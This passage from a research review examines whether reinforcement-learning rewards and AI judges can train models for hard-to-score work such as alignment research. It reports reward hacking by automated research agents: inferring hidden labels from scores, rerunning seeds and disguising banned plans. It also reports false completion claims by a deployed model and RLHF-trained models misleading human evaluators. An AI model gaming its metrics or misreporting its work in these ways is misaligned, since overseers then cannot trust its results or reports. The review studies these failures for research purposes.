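Training on checked mathematics alone produced 45% as much gain as conversation training on AlpacaEval and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. That is substantial transfer, but training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap with conversation training. An existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects scored about the same as the mathematics model, with 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. The ranking also held with a larger starting model and with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, although Gemini gave lower scores and the gap was smaller (8.9 against 21.9 on AlpacaEval).

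The table helps separate habits of reasoning from good judgement. An answer check gives a clear explanation and a muddled one the same reward if both reach the right number, so it can't teach the policy to prefer the clear one. Switching to a reward model made little difference on mathematics prompts, where good answers are similar, but added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts covered many subjects. The policy seems to learn what people like mainly when the reward measures it and the prompts allow good answers to differ.

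The last row makes the evidence for transfer harder to interpret. The model trained on conversation never saw an answer key, yet it did nearly as well on MATH500 as the model trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may recognise some correct reasoning. The base model may also have had most of the ability already, and either kind of training may have brought it out. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even random rewards improved Qwen models' mathematics but helped other model families much less. Some of the gain in conversation could have the same cause, and a run with random rewards would show how much.

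The result was different for creative writing. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) compared models trained on mathematics with their own models, which they trained with a reward model to reason before answering everyday requests. They conclude that reasoning learned from mathematics doesn't carry over well, because all their own models scored higher on average across conversation and creative writing. But many of the mathematics models had learned by imitation, and some of the researchers' own models had first imitated answers from Gemini.

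Their closest comparison is between two models that started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and went straight to reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval, the starting model scored 4.5, the mathematics model 35.4 and the model trained on everyday requests 54.0. In creative writing, the scores were 39.1, 53.2 and 54.0, so training on mathematics helped almost as much as training on everyday requests. This is only suggestive, because different teams trained the two models with different methods and an AI judge graded the writing. In the spy game described earlier, by contrast, training on mathematics made a model's stories worse.

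Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps with open-ended requests. In six pairs of runs with the same reward model, one model reasoned before answering and the other didn't. Reasoning raised the conversation average by 3 to 8 points in every pair, but its effect on creative writing ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 5. The best model learned to list the constraints in a request, group related ideas and revise its plan. Reasoning can therefore help on fuzzy tasks, although these models practised it on such tasks and were rewarded for the result.

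### Honesty about one's own work

None of these experiments measured whether training on mathematics or code makes a model more honest about what it has done. The closest test is HaluEval, which measures how well a model recognises invented statements. Huan and colleagues' model improved on it from 35.7% to 40.7%, but a model that can recognise a false statement may still hide its own failures.

The usual reward for checkable tasks gives no reason to expect honesty to improve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on forecasting, points out that a right-or-wrong reward treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike, so a model's stated confidence can become less accurate even as its answers improve. For example, if a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 by guessing and gets 0 by saying it doesn't know.

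One remedy is to also ask the model for its confidence and subtract from its reward the squared difference between that confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The same model would then get an average reward of 0.09 if it stated 30% confidence, and −0.4 if it claimed to be certain. This teaches the model to be honest about how likely its answer is to be right. It doesn't directly reward a model for admitting that it left out a difficult experiment, because no answer key shows what is missing.

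Models in use provide some evidence that skill learned on checkable tasks doesn't automatically carry over. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts. Such models have practiced extensively on checkable tasks, but they have also had many other kinds of training, so the figure doesn't show which part taught them to make false claims.

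### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Developers can rely less on transfer if they find a checkable stand-in for the fuzzy task itself. One method needs a good reference answer but no judge to compare it with the policy's. The policy reasons about the question, and the system replaces its final answer with the reference. It then reads off how probable the policy itself considers each token of that reference. *GeneralThinker* (2026) defines the reward as

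reward = log P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

The reward is the sum of the log probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Reasoning gets a higher reward if it makes the reference answer easier to predict.

VeriFree, a method from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), uses the probability without the logarithm. If a chain of reasoning leads to the correct answer 30% of the time, an exact-match check gives a reward of 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same when there is only one correct way to write the answer, but VeriFree's reward is less noisy.

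The probability of a long reference answer is too close to zero to work well as a reward. If a reference has 200 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.80, the probability of the whole text is about 4 in 10²⁰. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.82 leaves the total almost at zero, but raises its logarithm from −44.6 to −39.7. *RLPR* (2025) avoids the problem by averaging the token probabilities. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared such rewards and found that only the logarithm worked well in every setting. Methods like VeriFree made no progress on long answers that no program can check, and on those answers even the logarithm did no better than training the model to imitate the references.

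For shorter answers, the signal can be quite accurate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in rewards, reports that on general questions RLPR's reward ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time. The figure was 61% for a rule-based check and 69% for a small verifier model. But RLPR's reward gives too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference. If the reference is "the steel became brittle in cold water", reasoning that leads to "low temperatures weakened the hull" may make the reference's exact wording unlikely.

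A research plan that improves on the reference has the same problem, because it leads away from the reference. An expert also has to write the reference, so the method applies that expert's judgement to many training attempts without correcting it.

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes training on another stand-in for open-ended tasks, multiple-choice questions made from open-ended data. Two models trained this way beat ordinary RLHF by 2.6 and 3.3 points on average across seven open-ended benchmarks. This is mild evidence that practice in choosing good answers helps a model write them. But the method requires someone to have already judged which choice is right.

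### Rewarding correct predictions

Events can supply an answer key that no expert has to write. The policy predicts something it can't yet know, either because it hasn't happened or because it happened after the model's training data ends. *FutureWorld* (2026) lets a policy search for evidence about open questions and rewards it once the answers are known:

reward = −(predicted probability − outcome)²

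The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If an event has a 70% chance, predicting 70% gives an average reward of −0.21, while predicting 100% gives −0.30 and 50% gives −0.25. The policy therefore gets the highest average reward by predicting the true chance. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation can spoil this incentive, a result that *AlphaBet* credits to Bereket and Leskovec (2025).

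The method improves forecasts. The policy in *FutureWorld* got better over eight days of training when tested on the same 500 questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) found that a model trained on resolved events beat both its starting model and a larger one, including on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a combination of trained models gave more accurate forecasts and more reliable probabilities than leading reasoning models.

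Forecasting requires weighing incomplete evidence, so it resembles hard-to-check work more than algebra does. But one outcome is weak evidence of how good the reasoning behind a forecast was. Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that about 30% of the events that a perfect forecaster gives a 70% chance won't happen. Rewarding single outcomes can also teach a model to write reasoning that merely justifies what happened. Xu and colleagues recommend testing on questions that were still open during training, since the model might otherwise have seen the answers.

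Prediction also covers only questions that someone has asked and whose answers will become known. A model could become very good at predicting experimental results without learning which experiments are worth running.

### Transfer to a task that nobody can score

Bowkis and colleagues think that models write well because writing is easy to judge and give feedback on, not because of transfer. Yin and colleagues' results partly support this, because a reward based on human preferences improved conversation far more than checked answers did. But training on checked mathematics still improved conversation considerably, at least in a base model, so feedback on similar tasks isn't the whole explanation. Neither finding is much evidence about research questions on which the people giving feedback are often wrong.

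Bowkis and colleagues also argue that nobody can directly measure transfer to a task that nobody can score. Suppose a developer wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. The developer could train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because a program can check those predictions. But if the tests don't measure honesty reliably, even excellent scores won't reveal the flaw. The developer would need some other way to tell whether the experiments the model designs are any good.

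They suggest two substitutes with known answers: tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't, and research completed after the model's training data ends. With these, researchers could tell the explanations apart by training four copies of one base model for the same number of steps. The first would practise only checkable tasks from many fields. The second would do fuzzy tasks graded by non-specialists, the third would do both, and the fourth would receive random rewards. Specialists would then grade all four, without knowing which was which, on everyday writing and on research tasks that non-specialists judge badly.

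If Amodei is right, the first copy should clearly beat the fourth on both kinds of task. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the second copy should write well, but on the research tasks it should impress non-specialists more than specialists. Researchers could also test honesty by including an impossible step and counting how often each copy admits that it didn't complete the step.

A good result for the first copy would still come from tasks that specialists can grade. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to extend it to tasks that nobody can grade. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation that reliably predicts when skill will carry over, or they could find a better way to evaluate the task itself. Scalable oversight is one candidate for the second option. Under that option, a developer who relies on transfer could train without a judge for the fuzzy task but would still need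 one to check whether the training had worked.

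## Whether research can be scored well enough to train on

Research combines work that a program can check with judgements that experts dispute. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method makes a model more honest. It has to decide whether the question is worth asking, plan an experiment, write the code, measure honesty, interpret the results and write a paper. A program can check whether the code runs, and it can compute a score if the team already has a good honesty test. An AI judge could grade the plan and the paper against a rubric. It is harder to reward the team for choosing a good question or interpreting the results correctly, because it may take years to learn whether it did.

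### Research with a score to improve

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026 by Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues at Anthropic, tested Leike's idea that researchers can make much of alignment research measurable. The group gave AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This is a small-scale version of people supervising a model more capable than they are.

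On the main dataset, a model had to pick which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. A weak model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled the training examples and made many mistakes. The agents had to train a strong model with 4 billion parameters on those labels without teaching it the same mistakes. They were scored by PGR, with the weak model as the baseline and a copy of the strong model trained on the correct labels as the ceiling.

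Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel. Each could propose ideas, train models in an isolated environment, and read the others' findings and code. When an agent submitted predictions for the test questions, a server returned the PGR but not the correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

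However, the agents had more time and more freedom. They worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for seven days. They could also invent new methods, while the researchers tuned old ones. The agents could submit as often as they liked and chose their methods using the same test that produced the final score, so 0.97 is probably too high.

Results on other data better show what the agents had found. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on mathematics and code. Both worked on mathematics, but only one worked on code. They also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's own preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

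The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so they could label solutions without using either model's judgement. In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents repeated a training run with different random settings and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out hidden labels from how the score changed with their submissions.

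None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Some tricks even worked on test questions chosen to differ from the training data, which should have exposed them. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend using entirely new datasets to test any method that agents discover.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner took more precautions in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study also from Anthropic. Agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. For each method it tried, an agent wrote a short paper before seeing any results, then trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the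 model had closed on each of three to five benchmarks.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Suppose one method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 2% on a third, and another closes 40% on all three. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 54% against 40%, but the lower geometric mean, 23% against 40%. An agent therefore gained little by fixing the behaviour on only some of the benchmarks.

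The researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on that benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. An AI auditor that invented its own scenarios found improvement in almost every comparison. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

For a human comparison, 28 safety researchers, who had all published on at least one of the ten failures, had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner take the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the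 benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent retrained the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a banned plan. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure. The true number of cheating methods could be higher, because the model that confirmed each case was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and it may have accepted some of the same shortcuts.

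Honest attempts seemed to make models worse at following instructions, which the score didn't reflect. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test for following instructions could miss a drop of about 11 points. In all ten main runs, the reported method lowered the model's result on that test, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass and could have been partly chance, but a drop in every run suggests a real loss.

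The team also tried a case closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the score is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

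### What people decided before there was a score

In both studies, people did a lot of work before the agents began. Wen and colleagues chose two models that differed greatly in ability but were small enough to train in under two hours. They balanced the right and wrong programs at each level of difficulty, so that an agent couldn't guess a label from the question's difficulty. They also gave each agent a different research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few similar ideas and scored lower.

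Chen, Wen and Kirchner inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark before accepting it. They excluded benchmarks on which the starting model scored above 90%, because it had little room to improve, and those on which it scored below 5%, because it might be unable to do the task at all.

Someone also has to judge whether the scores measure what the researchers care about, such as whether a model with a better deception score will deceive people less in use. Chen, Wen and Kirchner argue that their setting is safer than the research that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because they use an objective benchmark to test whether a fix works. But people chose the benchmarks, and a language model grades the answers on some of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for how models behave in use, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure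 has no benchmark.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta tested whether agents can design evaluations too. They asked an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for other research agents.

A good benchmark is difficult, but an agent rewarded only for low model scores could write broken tasks, because models also score badly when a task is impossible or its answer key is wrong. Li, Jin and colleagues had AI judges check each benchmark for such problems. In one draft, the judges found that supposedly neutral evidence files contained notes that gave away the answers.

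With no human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5, which had taken no part in the design, scored 98 out of 100. The researchers then asked for a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell when a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version built from a person's one-sentence description of the aim, and 65.9 on the version for which a person had written detailed instructions and selected the source material.

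Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the agent worked without direction in just one run, where it also chose a different topic. The results therefore give only a rough idea of how much people contributed, but they suggest that specifying what to measure and how is more useful than naming a topic.

Wen and colleagues question whether agents need research taste. If taste means picking directions that turn out well, trying many directions might work just as well. This is plausible when an experiment takes two hours and a score shows which idea worked best. But trying many directions doesn't help decide whether weak-to-strong supervision was the right problem to give the agents, because the score only measures progress on that problem.

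### Plans graded without carrying them out

Developers could instead reward a model for its research plans, before anyone runs an experiment. Ye and Benton trained models to write experiment plans, but relied on another model's grades to measure the improvement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked human experts to compare plans, and also found a way to make rubrics for thousands of research problems without having experts write them.

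Their method creates research problems and grading criteria from published papers. A language model reads a paper and describes the problem it addresses, including any constraints, without revealing the solution. It then writes 15 criteria that a good plan should meet, and a second model keeps the best ten. For the machine-learning version, the researchers collected 6,872 problems from papers accepted at leading conferences.

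In one problem, the task is to improve language models' instructions for using software tools. Some of the criteria repeat requirements in the question, such as making the process fully automatic. Others come from the paper's solution, such as exploring a wide range of possible uses and stopping the revisions before they fit past examples too closely. The policy is given only the question, so it has to come up with the second kind itself.

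The policy was Qwen3-30B, and a frozen copy of it graded the plans. The copy could judge them because it saw the criteria and a summary of the paper's solution, neither of which the policy saw. For each criterion, the judge listed any general faults in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness, poor justification or needless expense. A criterion counted only if the judge found no fault, and the reward was the share of criteria that counted, minus a penalty for breaking the format.

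Plans became much longer in early runs, because a longer plan is more likely to mention what the rubric requires. The researchers therefore penalised any plan over 750 words, but did not limit the length of the policy's reasoning beforehand.

For the final test, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 problems. Three experts judged each pair and could spend 45 minutes on it, or 225 hours in all. They preferred the trained model's plans overall, but not in every respect:

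| What the experts compared | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research results | 73.4% |
| Soundness of the experiments | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless steps | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, a consistent but fairly small improvement. The low result for feasibility probably reflects a weakness in the judge. During training, the judge's marks for efficient use of money and effort kept rising, while those from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 fell. After about 120 training steps, Sonnet's overall marks also began to diverge from the judge's, and the later plans contained more superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

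They needed a stronger model to find that stopping point. For a developer's best model, they say, human experts would have to do these checks. Even leading models may be poor substitutes for experts on individual plans. The majority verdict of three such models scored only 0.297 for agreement with the human majority, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging over many plans could still show whether a model had improved.

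Rubrics based on papers also favour the approach used in the paper. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, but some of the rest may describe one solution among several. A simpler experiment that answers the same question could lose marks for leaving out steps that only the original experiment needed.

Nobody carried out the plans, so the figure for likely research results is the experts' prediction. Testing the plans would be slow even in machine learning, and in medicine it could harm people. Goel and colleagues also left the choice of problem to human researchers, because they think humans should judge novelty and value.

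### Why judges preferred worse papers

AI judges can prefer papers for the wrong reasons. This is a problem for using papers as the basis for a reward, which might seem convenient because they are the part of research that readers see. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes an experiment that Meta published in September 2026. Researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from a published computer-science paper and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. AI judges then compared the replacement with the original, with the two presented in both orders.

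The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models did the writing and judging. Rubrics made the problem worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task in the usual way, the AI-written section scored higher every time. The criteria tended to reward breadth and fluent prose, and to penalise experts for leaving things out on purpose. For example, a good introduction may skip most of the results because the paper presents them later, but it would lose marks if the rubric required the main results.

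Training on such rewards would teach a model to write more AI slop, meaning polished text with little substance. An AI-written section could sometimes be better than the original, but *on slop 1*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar mismatch in a blind comparison. Its writer preferred human text to a model's rewrite 90% of the time, while the AI judge preferred the human text only 5% of the time. This reflects one person's taste, but it shows how much an AI judge can disagree with the reader it is supposed to represent.

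Meta's team repaired the rubrics by treating the expert passages as the standard. A model wrote alternatives to each passage, and the team revised the instructions for generating rubrics until the expert versions scored higher. The team could then train a writing model on the new rubrics and repeat the process to find weaknesses in its improved writing. In a small trial with sections from 13 papers, the human text went from scoring an average of 4.2 points below the AI text to 2.76 points above it on papers held out for validation.

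This assumes that the expert's version is better and that the rubric rewards what makes it better. If the experts also happen to write longer sentences or cite more papers, a rubric could favour their versions by rewarding those habits, and training would then teach the policy the same habits. Checking the rubric on new papers doesn't rule this out, because experts in the same field may share them.

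The team used the repaired rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B. On a scale where human writing scored 10, the model's paper sections scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three rubrics. Its stories improved from 2.8 to 8.2, but its Wikipedia writing only from 2.7 to 4.0. The Meta researcher Jason Weston claimed on social media that the team had solved the problem of AI slop.

The human evidence for that claim consists of 38 judgements. In 18 of them, researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred the trained model's section to the untrained model's 16 times. Other readers preferred the trained model's stories 19 times out of 20. Margins this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few judgements. But all 38 compared the trained model with the untrained one, so they don't show whether readers would find its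 writing nearly as good as an expert's, as one might infer from the score of 9.60. Novaknown reported that nobody outside Meta had yet tested the method.

### Whole projects judged by the original authors

Agents that can improve a score or write a good plan may still fail at a complete project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They used two submissions to the NeurIPS conference that were not yet public, so the agent couldn't have found the results online. The agent received the main question behind each paper, and the original authors, who had spent months on that question, graded its answer.

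One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credits and access to several AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering, apart from one software bug that the researchers fixed. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and a few minor results interesting, but thought neither paper had made substantial progress on its question.

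The agents failed mainly at deciding what to do next. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, often after small, inconclusive tests. It then spent most of its remaining time supporting a negative result. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use.

The agent with the data-detection question also read too much into its results. Several signals inside the model failed to detect a change, and the agent concluded that no such signal would work. The author reviewing the paper called this a huge leap. Even perfect code and correct numbers would not have made that conclusion any stronger.

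Li, Jin and colleagues' benchmark of reviewers' criticisms suggests a possible reward for this kind of judgement. In public peer reviews, a reviewer often states a weakness, the authors reply, and the reviewer then says whether the reply is satisfactory. A program could reward a model for predicting that verdict. However, a reviewer may accept a persuasive reply that doesn't solve the problem, so the model would also learn to agree with reviewers' mistakes.

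Reviews by AI, such as those in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, are another possible reward. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human authors later criticised, and the agent's main AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. An agent trained with such reviews as its reward might learn to respond better.

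Kirgis and colleagues see this possibility but point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Such a reviewer would also be useless for training with GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of equal scores. Giving the AI reviewers the original authors' papers, mixed with weaker ones, would better test whether they can recognise good research. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Training a policy to win approval would strongly reward it for finding such lenient reviewers.

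Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in these projects. Their agents dropped attractive claims when experiments didn't support them, whereas Wen and colleagues' agents had repeatedly exploited their score. The difference could be due to the models or the instructions, but it may also matter that Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no single number to maximise. If so, adding a reward for the finished paper could change their behaviour.

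Expense would be another obstacle. A GRPO group of eight attempts at these projects could cost up to $24,000 for the models alone and would produce only eight scores. Experts would also need days to judge the papers in depth. A training run like DeepSeek's, with millions of graded answers, is infeasible for projects of this size.

These are early results from only two research questions. The authors who graded the papers knew an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They released their evidence for others to check, except material on the paper that is still private. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems appeared. They plan to test newer models.

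### Results whose value takes years to appear

A published result may turn out to be wrong, or matter for a reason that nobody expected. Waiting to find out would make reinforcement learning extremely slow. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents could test about 150 methods for each failure because each training run took half an hour. If each test took a month, five agents working in parallel would need two and a half years to test that many.

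Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect this problem to grow. Some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and researchers may need many of these long runs to see them reliably. Alignment could then improve more slowly than general capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

Conference acceptance gives an earlier signal, within months. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that about half of the papers NeurIPS accepts would be rejected if the process were repeated, judging by the conference's tests in which two committees reviewed the same papers. A model trained on those decisions would also learn what persuades reviewers who spend only a few hours on a paper, which may differ from what other researchers later find useful.

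Developers could instead use old research, for which the later evidence already exists, so they could reward a model at once rather than wait years for feedback. Another benchmark by Li, Jin and colleagues, Graveyard Bench, draws on medical practices that later trials overturned, clinical trials that failed to support their hypotheses, and psychology findings that other researchers couldn't reproduce. A model proposes an idea, and its score depends on whether the evidence has already ruled that idea out.

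Claude Opus 5 scored 84.4 out of 100 on the hardest version that passed the quality checks. Its pre-training data may have described many of these failures, so the score could reflect memory more than judgement. A fairer test would use questions that other researchers settled after the model's training cutoff, but few such questions exist for a new model. Avoiding research directions known to fail is also easier than finding one that works.

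The historical record also has gaps, because researchers usually publish the ideas that succeeded and leave out promising ones that failed. A model trained on papers therefore learns from a misleading sample of research attempts. Wen and colleagues suggest that automated research could help, because agents record every failed attempt by default. Later models could learn from these logs which approaches tend to fail and why, but the logs would not cover questions that nobody thought to give the agents.

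## Whether better oversight and better capability training are the same thing

A reward for research plans and a human supervisor of research both have to separate good work from bad, so better oversight and better capability training can look like the same problem. Ye and Benton come close to treating them that way. They present their work as scalable oversight but measure a method's success by how much ability it brings out on fuzzy tasks.

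Stated strictly, this identity claim has two halves:

- Any method that judges fuzzy work more accurately is also a better training reward.
- Any reward that trains a better model is also a more accurate judge of that model's work.

Better oversight often improves capability training. In Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer, and the policy became better at mathematics. But when Whitehouse and colleagues showed their trained judge reference answers, the judge became 11 points more accurate and the policy's mathematics score didn't rise. Even very accurate specialists are also no use as a reward if they can't grade enough outputs.

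The second half is weaker. In another of Whitehouse and colleagues' runs, a small model that judged its own mathematics correctly only 57% of the time still improved by 3.6 points. A simple calculation shows how a reward can greatly improve a model yet be useless for finding its remaining mistakes.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose 50% of a model's outputs are correct, 45% are plainly wrong and 5% are persuasively wrong. Judge P accepts all the persuasively wrong outputs and judges the rest correctly. Judge R gives the wrong verdict on a random 5% of outputs, so both judges are 95% accurate.

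A developer keeps only the outputs that the judge accepts and trains the model to match them. Out of every 100 outputs, P accepts the 50 correct ones and the 5 persuasive errors, so the trained model is correct 90.9% of the time (50/55). All its remaining errors are persuasive. In the next round P accepts everything, so further training changes nothing.

R accepts 47.5 of the 50 correct outputs and 2.5 of the 50 wrong ones, which makes the trained model 95% correct. Each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong outputs by 19, so a second round brings the model to about 99.7% correct.

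| | Judge P | Judge R |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs before training | 50% | 50% |
| Correct outputs after one round | 90.9% | 95.0% |
| Correct outputs after two rounds | 90.9% | 99.7% |
| Outputs the judge accepts after one round | 100% | 90.5% |
| Wrong outputs the judge rejects, before training | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs the judge rejects, after one round | 0% | 95% |

The two judges were equally accurate but produced different rewards, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how good a reward is. Training with P nearly doubled the share of correct outputs, although P can't detect any of the errors the trained model still makes. P itself didn't change, but its accuracy fell from 95% to 90.9% because training removed the errors it could detect.

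R's acceptance rate is also misleading, but a developer who knows how often R errs can correct it. The true share of correct outputs is (share accepted − 0.05) / 0.90, which gives 95% when R accepts 90.5%. No such correction works for P, because it would accept 100% of the outputs whether 9% or 90% of them were persuasive errors.

Real judges fall between the two. Suppose that a critic helps P reject a random half of the persuasive errors each time. P's accuracy rises only from 95% to 97.5%, but the model now reaches 95.2% after one round, 97.6% after two and 98.8% after three. Halving R's error rate, by contrast, raises the second-round result only from 99.7% to 99.9%. Better oversight therefore comes closest to being the same thing as better capability training when it removes a judge's systematic errors, which is the aim of debate and critique.

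The calculation favors P by assuming that every question is alike. On a hard question, 1% of answers might be correct, 9% persuasively wrong and 90% plainly wrong. Training with P would then make the model persuasively wrong on that question 90% of the time, and a good average over all questions could hide this. Reinforcement learning can also do worse than copying accepted outputs, because a policy may learn persuasive errors that the original model almost never made.

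How much the remaining errors matter depends on the use. A writing assistant that goes from 50% to 90.9% acceptable drafts is a much better product, and its users can discard the bad drafts. But if a company relies on 20 independent safety assessments from the same model, all approved by P, there is an 85% chance that at least one is wrong. A safety decision may depend on the worst case rather than the average, which is what capability scores usually measure.

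### Using a judge to train or to audit

Suppose the developer also has a judge Q that always recognises the same half of the persuasive errors. Perhaps Q looks up quotations and so catches every error that rests on a made-up quotation.

If the developer trains with P and keeps Q for auditing, the model is 90.9% correct. Q rejects about 4.5% of its outputs, which proves that the perfect score P gives the model is wrong and provides examples to study. Training with both judges raises correctness to 95.2%, but both then accept every output, so the developer loses the only evidence that some are still wrong.

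In practice the two uses overlap. Ye and Benton's expert graded fresh samples to detect over-optimisation, and the same grades then went into the pool for revising the cheap judge. This does little harm as long as the expert's judgement is sound. If the expert consistently missed some kind of error, the revised judge could learn to miss it too, and the expert's next check would not catch it.

Keeping a judge out of training may not fully protect it either. In the Redwood Research post on his experience with Claude, Greenblatt noticed that his reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project when the agents working on it had already run their own periodic reviews. He suspects the agents had in effect optimised against one kind of review and that this partly carried over to a different one. The observation is informal, but it suggests that an audit should differ from the training reward in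 more than its wording.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, proposes examining a model's internal computations as a more distinct check. He argues that a more capable model can behave better during a test but isn't clearly better at not thinking about the test. However, training against such a check may spoil it too. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* imagined rewarding a model whenever a probe of its internal activity indicated that it was being truthful. The commenter expected this model to score as more truthful on the probe than a second model that gave identical answers but had never been trained against the probe.

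### Models that learned to convince people

Persuasive errors occur in practice, although the best-known experiment on them has serious problems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human judgement. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes for each program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training.

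| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become careless.

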